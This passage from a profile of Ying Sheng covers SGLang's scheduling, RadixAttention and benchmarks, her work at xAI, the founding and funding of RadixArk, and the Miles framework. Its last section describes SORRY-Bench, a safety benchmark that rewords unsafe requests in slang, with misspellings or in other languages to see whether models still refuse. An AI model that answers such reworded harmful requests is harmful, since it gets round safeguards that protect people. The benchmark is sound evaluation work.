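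To test the scheduler on realistic traffic, the team replayed requests from Chatbot Arena for ten minutes and treated each of its 27 models as a user. The unfairness score below adds up how far users fell behind the best-served user, excluding those who fell behind only because they asked for less.

| Scheduling method | Average unfairness score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 777 |
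| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 779 |
| Limit of 30 requests per minute | 309 | 747 |
| Limit of 5 requests per minute | 84 | 340 |

The counter made service more even without reducing speed. The strictest rate limit had the best score, but it more than halved the server's output.

### SGLang's programming language

SGLang is for programs that call a model many times, such as agents that plan, use a tool and then plan again. It has two parts, a small programming language and an engine, which can also work separately (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, *SGLang*, 2023).

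The language works inside Python and adds a few commands. `gen` generates text with the model, `select` picks the most probable of several given options, and `fork` copies the current prompt so that several continuations can run in parallel.

In one of the paper's examples, a program grades an essay about an image. It uses `select` to check whether the essay is about the image, and stops if it isn't. Otherwise, it forks the prompt into three copies so the model can judge clarity, originality and evidence at the same time. The program then joins the judgments and has the model write a summary and a letter grade in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The same program written with ordinary calls to a model would take about twice as many lines.

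### RadixAttention

The three copies in this example begin with the same text. The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so requests that begin identically can share the KV cache for their common beginning. Most engines deleted the cache when a request finished and recomputed it for the next one.

SGLang uses a method called RadixAttention to save and reuse its computations for text it has already processed. The engine arranges this text in a radix tree, in which each branch holds a sequence of tokens and each path from the root spells out a processed text. For a new request, the engine follows the tree as far as the text matches and computes only the rest. If the new text diverges partway along a branch, the engine splits the branch at that point.

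When memory runs out, the engine deletes the least recently used branch end first, so a shared beginning stays in memory as long as any cached text continues from it. The engine never deletes text that a running request needs. Cached text and running requests share the same memory, so under heavy load the engine can clear the cache to make room for a larger batch.

Suppose that six requests all start with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions. Three then continue with document A and three with document B, each 2,000 tokens long, and every request ends with its own 50-token question. The GPU has room for the instructions and only one of the documents. Leaving the answers aside, the engine has to process these numbers of prompt tokens:

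| Method | Calculation | Tokens computed |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 6 × (1,000 + 2,000 + 50) | 18,300 |
| Reuse, alternating between A and B | 1,000 + 6 × 2,000 + 6 × 50 | 13,300 |
| Reuse, all requests about A first | 1,000 + 2 × 2,000 + 6 × 50 | 5,300 |

Alternating wastes most of the possible savings, because each document pushes the other out of the cache just before the engine needs it again. SGLang therefore gives priority to the waiting request with the longest stored beginning. Zheng and his co-authors proved that this order maximizes reuse for a fixed set of requests if the cache can hold the longest request. But in live use, a request that shares nothing with the others may wait indefinitely. The paper leaves this problem to future work and suggests combining SGLang with fair scheduling, citing Sheng's paper on the subject.

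### Faster structured output

Programs often need answers in a fixed format. To enforce a format, an engine converts it into a finite state machine, which specifies the characters allowed at each point. At every step, the engine blocks tokens that would break the format.

When the required format fixes part of the output, such as an opening `{"summary": "`, an ordinary engine still runs the model several times to produce those characters. SGLang merges each such stretch of the map into a single step and adds the whole string at once. On a test that required JSON output, this increased throughput by 1.6 times.

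The shortcut can distort answers. If the permitted grades are "Excellent", "Above Average", "Fair" and "Below Average", a model may write "A" as the top letter grade, and the engine will complete it as "Above Average". Listing the options in the prompt helps but doesn't remove the problem.

### How much faster was it?

The SGLang paper reports up to 6.4 times the throughput of existing systems and up to 3.7 times lower latency. The 6.4 figure is the best result from comparisons across many workloads with three systems: vLLM version 0.2.5, Guidance and LMQL. The last two are systems for writing programs that use language models. The tests used models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, running on Nvidia A10G and A100 GPUs.

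Most of the workloads suited SGLang because their prompts shared text, such as multiple-choice tests that repeat the same worked examples before every question, agents that reuse a template, and problems with several lines of reasoning from one starting point. The engine found between 50% and 99% of prompt tokens in its cache. Conversations with long answers sped up very little, because reuse saves work on the prompt and the engine still has to produce each answer token by token. When nothing could be reused, maintaining the tree took 0.2 of 74.3 seconds, so leaving the feature on barely slows the engine.

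The engine was tested with real users on Chatbot Arena. After a month, 74% of prompt tokens for Vicuna-33B were already in the engine's cache, and the first token of an answer arrived 1.7 times faster on average.

### Who made SGLang?

The paper has twelve authors, listed in full in the references of *XGrammar-2* (2026). Lianmin Zheng is first, Sheng's doctoral adviser Clark Barrett is second to last, and Sheng is last. Chuyue Sun, Sheng's co-author on Clover, is also listed. In computer systems research, the last author often directed the work. It would be unusual for a doctoral student with a minor role to be listed last, but the order alone doesn't show what Sheng did.

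The SGLang paper's author list is the best evidence of who did the original work, and it supports describing Sheng as one of several creators, alongside Zheng. Some news reports from 2026 give a simpler account. Chowdhry (2026), in *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding*, describes RadixArk, which Sheng founded with Banghua Zhu, as a company started by SGLang's creators. Doolpa's *RadixArk Raises $100M Seed to Grow SGLang Inference Engine* credits the two of them with SGLang's first release in 2023. Zhu co-authored S-LoRA and the fairness paper, but he isn't an author of the SGLang paper. TechCrunch, in *Sources* (2026), more cautiously called Sheng "a key contributor" and traced the project to Ion Stoica's laboratory at Berkeley.

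### SGLang and vLLM in 2026

The 6.4-fold figure is a poor guide to how SGLang compares with vLLM today. The SGLang team chose to test against an older version of vLLM because the latest version at the time already included part of RadixAttention as an experimental option.

Prem AI's *vLLM vs SGLang vs LMDeploy* reports that, running the small model Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU, SGLang reached about 16,200 tokens per second and vLLM 12,500, a 29% lead for SGLang. A third engine, LMDeploy, came within 1% of SGLang. Local AI Master's *SGLang vs vLLM* (2026) gives nearly the same figures, 16,215 and 12,553, so both probably rely on the same test. It also reports a wait for the first token of 79 milliseconds with SGLang and 103 with vLLM.

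The result depends heavily on the workload. According to Spheron's *vLLM vs SGLang 2026*, the engines are within 5% of each other in throughput when most prompts are different, while SGLang has lower latency when more than 60% of requests begin with the same text. This fits how RadixAttention works, but Spheron and Prem AI are vendors, so their blog posts are weaker evidence than a controlled study.

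The software company Red Hat, which published Clyburn's (2026) guide to choosing between the engines, *vLLM vs. SGLang*, also has a stake in the comparison because it treats vLLM as part of its own inference software. An analysis by Ant Ling names Red Hat as one of vLLM's main contributors and xAI, Skywork, Oracle and LinkedIn as SGLang's. The two projects share 194 code contributors.

SGLang, which LMSYS hosts, runs on more than 400,000 GPUs and produces trillions of tokens a day, according to the project's documentation. An earlier description, from the second half of 2025, gave a figure of more than a million GPUs. Both are the project's own estimates, and the large drop suggests neither is precise. Developers also use SGLang to train models. The project's newer description lists several frameworks that use it to generate trial answers for reinforcement learning. In July 2026, LMSYS (2026)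 announced support for leading open models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, using code by RadixArk, Google and volunteers.

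## Why did she join and leave xAI, and what does she do now?

Sheng left university research for industry in 2024, the year SGLang became public. Her first job after her doctorate may have been at Databricks, a data and AI software company co-founded by Ion Stoica, her host at Berkeley. Her own list of positions doesn't include Databricks. The claim comes from Blockchain.News' *RadixArk Launches Open AI Infrastructure Platform to Democratize Frontier-Level AI Development* (2025), a summary of her announcement of RadixArk that links RadixArk's "open spirit" to her time at Databricks. The summary seems to be machine-written and mixes her statements with market forecasts, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, she was at Databricks only briefly, because she was at xAI by October 2024.

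### xAI

xAI is the company that Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models. Sheng has given the spread of SGLang as her reason for joining. She led the inference team together with Lianmin Zheng, the first author of the SGLang paper. Zheng's speaker biography for the Linux Foundation describes the team's task as building efficient and reliable infrastructure to run Grok. It mentions only his own leadership, while Sheng writes that she co-led the team, and neither account shows how they divided the work.

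SGLang did spread at xAI. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, called it "a crucial part of the infrastructure" there because it ran large models faster and more efficiently than many alternatives. He was speaking as an investor in RadixArk, in the company's press release, but he was also in a position to know how xAI used SGLang.

Sheng dates her departure to August 2025, though a Chinese profile puts it in July. 轻斟浅醉Violet (2026) posted a summary of her video interview with the Chinese podcast Silicon Valley 101, titled *对话盛颖* ("A Conversation with Ying Sheng"). According to the summary, SGLang had grown too quickly for volunteers working in their spare time to meet the demand, so she gave up xAI shares that were about to vest, or become hers to keep, and started a company. The detail about the shares is plausible, because start-ups commonly hold back an employee's first shares for a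 year and Sheng had been at xAI for about ten months. The value of the shares isn't public.

A serving engine is hard to maintain in spare time. New models and chips often need new code, and companies that run the engine for paying customers can't wait for a volunteer to find time to fix a fault. The strain had begun before Sheng joined xAI. In the summer of 2024, according to Blockchain.News, she spent long sessions debugging SGLang with Zheng and other contributors.

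### RadixArk

Sheng is chief executive of RadixArk, which she founded with Banghua Zhu, its chief technology officer. Zhu came from Nvidia and had worked with her on S-LoRA and the fairness paper. The company's name presumably refers to RadixAttention, SGLang's method of reusing earlier computations. Sheng announced the company in December 2025, after they had been running it for a few months. Its first developers came from SGLang and related projects, including slime and AReaL, two open-source systems for reinforcement learning.

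On 5 May 2026, RadixArk announced a $100 million seed round, a start-up's first large investment. The venture capital firm Accel led the round and Spark Capital co-led it. The company put its value at $400 million, a figure the Wall Street Journal also reported, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026). This "post-money" valuation includes the new investment, so the investors valued the existing business at $300 million and received about a quarter of the company.

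| Kind of investor | Names in the company's announcement |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia (through its venture arm, NVentures), AMD, MediaTek |
| Heads of chip makers, as individuals | Lip-Bu Tan (Intel), Hock Tan (Broadcom) |
| Investment firms | Accel, Spark Capital, Salience Capital, A&E Investments, HOF Capital, Walden Catalyst Ventures, LDV Partners, WTT Investment |
| People from AI companies | Igor Babuschkin (xAI), John Schulman (OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab), Soumith Chintala (Thinking Machines Lab), Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face), William Fedus (Periodic Labs), Eric Zelikman (humans&), Logan Kilpatrick (Google) |
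| People from other software companies | Olivier Pomel (Datadog), Robert Nishihara (Anyscale) |

SiliconANGLE also lists Databricks as an investor, but the company's announcement doesn't.

### How it plans to earn money

SGLang is free, so RadixArk plans to make money by selling managed infrastructure, running the software for paying customers. The platform would cover training a company's own model, fine-tuning an open one, reinforcement learning, and serving the finished model to users. Customers would keep ownership and control of their models. Databricks built a similar business around Spark, an open-source data-processing program.

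The plan depends on many companies wanting to train models as well as rent them. In *Our Investment in RadixArk* (2026), Ivan Zhou and Josh Fang of Accel argue that they will, because good open models are now widely available and the difficulty has moved from building models to operating them. Their example is Decagon, which runs 80% of its workloads on models it trained itself. A single AI company is weak evidence about businesses in general, and Accel profits if the argument is right.

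RadixArk could also sell savings on hardware. TMTPost's *“榨”出硅的极限* ("Squeezing Silicon to the Limit"), a Silicon Valley 101 article from August 2026, gives the example of a $4 million rack of Nvidia chips, where about half the money is wasted if poor scheduling keeps the chips only half busy. The article claims that raising their use from 50% to above 90% is like getting another rack for free. At 90%, the rack does 1.8 times as much work, so the gain is closer to four-fifths of a rack, worth about $3.2 million.

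Measurements suggest the waste is real but varies widely. The article cites a Carnegie Mellon study that monitored 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days. The GPUs spent nearly 20% of their running time waiting while they appeared to be busy, which used about 11% of the energy. Waiting used 65% of the energy for a set of inference requests from a coding service and 52% for a set from chat. Better software can't remove all of this waste, because some of the waiting happens when no requests are coming in.

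RadixArk faces strong competition. vLLM's developers also started a company, which raised a seed round of more than $100 million. The inference companies Baseten and Fireworks AI had reached valuations of $13 billion and $17.5 billion, and Fireworks had annualised revenue of more than $1 billion. Both are listed as sponsors of SGLang's 2026 summit, so if RadixArk offered a hosted service, it would compete with companies whose support SGLang needs.

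Zhou and Fang say the company's main goal for now is the open-source projects, with commercial products to follow "over time". RadixArk's announcement included no prices or revenue figures.

### Miles

RadixArk released Miles, its open-source framework for reinforcement learning, in November 2025. Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it try tasks and scoring the results. It suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can often check an answer even if nobody has written an example solution.

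Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and a checker gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0. If two answers are correct, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, so the correct answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. The updated model then answers new problems, and the cycle repeats many times.

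Each cycle needs inference, to generate the answers, and training, to change the weights. Miles coordinates the two and uses SGLang for the inference. LMSYS demonstrated Miles and SGLang together in March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. Some trial answers are much longer than others, so GPUs that finish early may have to wait. An asynchronous system reduces the waiting by starting to train before all the answers are ready, but some answers then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

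Miles includes an asynchronous component called MrlX, which trains several agents at once in a shared simulated environment, where they can learn from one another.

Miles also compresses models to save memory. SiliconANGLE reports that it can fit a model with one trillion parameters on a single high-end graphics card, but this is almost certainly a mistake. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 500 GB, and a card such as the Nvidia H200 holds 141 GB. A server with eight of these cards holds about 1,100 GB, so the original claim was probably about a single server.

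### Work in 2026

RadixArk has put much of its effort into making SGLang run on different kinds of chips. On 30 July 2026 it announced a partnership with Google Cloud on TPUs. According to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs*, developers could already use SGL-JAX, a version written with JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. RadixArk planned a second version for later that year, based on PyTorch, which most AI researchers use. The partners also promised that new open models would run on TPUs the same day as on GPUs.

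Both versions keep SGLang's usual commands, so a company can move its work between GPUs and TPUs without rewriting its own programs. Bill Jia, a vice president of engineering at Google, said this would remove the "migration tax" on developers. It would also help Google win customers from Nvidia.

Sheng still does research and was the last author of a paper at OSDI 2026, a leading computer systems conference. She also represents SGLang in public, for instance on a panel about open source at GTC.

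The largest gathering of the year was the SGLang Summit, which LMSYS held at Fort Mason in San Francisco on 12 and 13 November. SGLang announced speakers including Lip-Bu Tan of Intel, Aravind Srinivas of the search company Perplexity, Lilian Weng of OpenAI, and executives from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's cloud business. More than 50 companies supported the event. An earlier SGLang programme, for a different venue, listed Sheng and Zhu as opening the summit with a 45-minute talk on the project's plans, but it doesn't show whether the talk went ahead in that form or what she said.

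SGLang's *Events* lists two RadixArk events after the summit: a workshop with Nvidia in New York at the end of November, on using SGLang and Miles to train agents that use tools, and a social event with Oracle on 8 December at NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

### Why she wants infrastructure to be open

Sheng describes RadixArk's mission as making "frontier-level AI infrastructure open and accessible to everyone". In the Silicon Valley 101 interview, she said this infrastructure includes models, training, reinforcement learning and developers' tools as well as an inference engine. She thinks people should be able to combine these freely and keep producing models that suit their own purposes.

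One of her arguments is that private infrastructure wastes engineers' time. A few large companies keep the best systems private, so everyone else has to rebuild the same schedulers, compilers, serving engines and training pipelines. Shared versions would free those engineers for other work. Richard Chen, who works for her at RadixArk, told Silicon Valley 101 that Anthropic has more than 200 people working on inference, which few start-ups could afford. But openness doesn't end duplication, since SGLang and vLLM are both open and do much the same job.

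In RadixArk's announcement, she predicted that the useful applications people build on shared systems will matter more than who owns the largest private infrastructure. She wants to make those systems "orders of magnitude cheaper", which would mean cutting their cost at least a hundredfold. Keeping chips busier can provide only a small part of that, since going from 50% to full use doubles the output. Most of the saving would have to come from better chips, smaller models and new methods.

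Shared software also can't give everyone equal access to hardware. Zhu told Silicon Valley 101 that demand for inference had grown so much that every company was short of chips. Efficient software helps a small company do more with its chips, but it also helps a company that can buy a hundred thousand of them.

Some of her reasons are about how infrastructure should be built. According to the interview summary, she believed that infrastructure is a product in its own right and should be stable and elegant, and that engineers should solve problems at the root. She called this the "romance" of infrastructure. Her longer-term aim is to build a "next generation of AI". She has given few public details about it, so it is better understood as an ambition than a technical plan.

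### A community project and a company

RadixArk's investors have a commercial interest in SGLang. The chip makers among them want popular software to run well on their products, and the venture capital firms want a large return. Volunteers, universities and other companies also contribute to the code, and they may want different things.

According to 轻斟浅醉Violet's summary, Sheng answers that SGLang still belongs to the open-source community and that RadixArk doesn't need to own it, since inference is only the company's starting point. This fits the company's plan to charge for services built on SGLang. Anyone who dislikes SGLang's direction can also copy the code and develop it separately.

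However, a company can strongly influence a project it doesn't own. RadixArk is one of SGLang's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, and it describes its founders as the project's "creators and core maintainers". If the people who know the engine best all work for one company, they are likely to put its customers' problems first. A separate copy would be of limited use without engineers able to maintain it. LMSYS counted more than 1,700 contributors in July, but such totals usually include people who made a single small change, so they don't measure how much the project depends on RadixArk.

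RadixArk is also closely connected to the non-profit LMSYS. Sheng helped found both, the LMSYS blog published RadixArk's announcement with Google, and RadixArk sponsored the summit that LMSYS organised.

Nvidia, AMD and the head of Intel are rivals with stakes in RadixArk, which makes it harder for any of them to turn SGLang to its own advantage. Nvidia's investment also didn't prevent RadixArk's partnership with Google, which helps customers move away from Nvidia's chips. A smaller chip maker with no stake or partnership might still have to wait longer for SGLang to support its chips. RadixArk will face a harder test when it has products to sell and must decide whether to put a valuable new feature in the free engine or only in the paid service.

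### AI risk and safety

Sheng appears to have taken no public position on catastrophic risks from AI, safety policy or regulation. The closest she has come is to wish for a future in which people live alongside powerful AI without losing out. This suggests that she expects AI to become very capable and thinks people could lose from it, but it doesn't show which dangers she has in mind or what she thinks governments should do.

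Her case for open infrastructure also leaves a safety question unanswered, because tools that make it cheaper to train and run models are also available to people who want to remove a model's safeguards. Supporters of openness often reply that outside researchers need the same tools to find and fix faults. Sheng's published statements focus on cost, access and duplicated work.

She is one of the many co-authors of SORRY-Bench (2024), a test of whether language models refuse unsafe requests. Earlier tests contained many examples of some kinds of harm and few of others, so a model could score well overall and still have serious gaps. SORRY-Bench has more than 40 categories, with ten requests in each. It also includes altered versions of the requests, for example in slang, with spelling mistakes or in other languages, to test whether a model that refuses the plain version will answer the altered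 one. SORRY-Bench measures how often models comply, and Sheng's co-authorship isn't evidence of her views on what they should refuse or how governments should regulate them.
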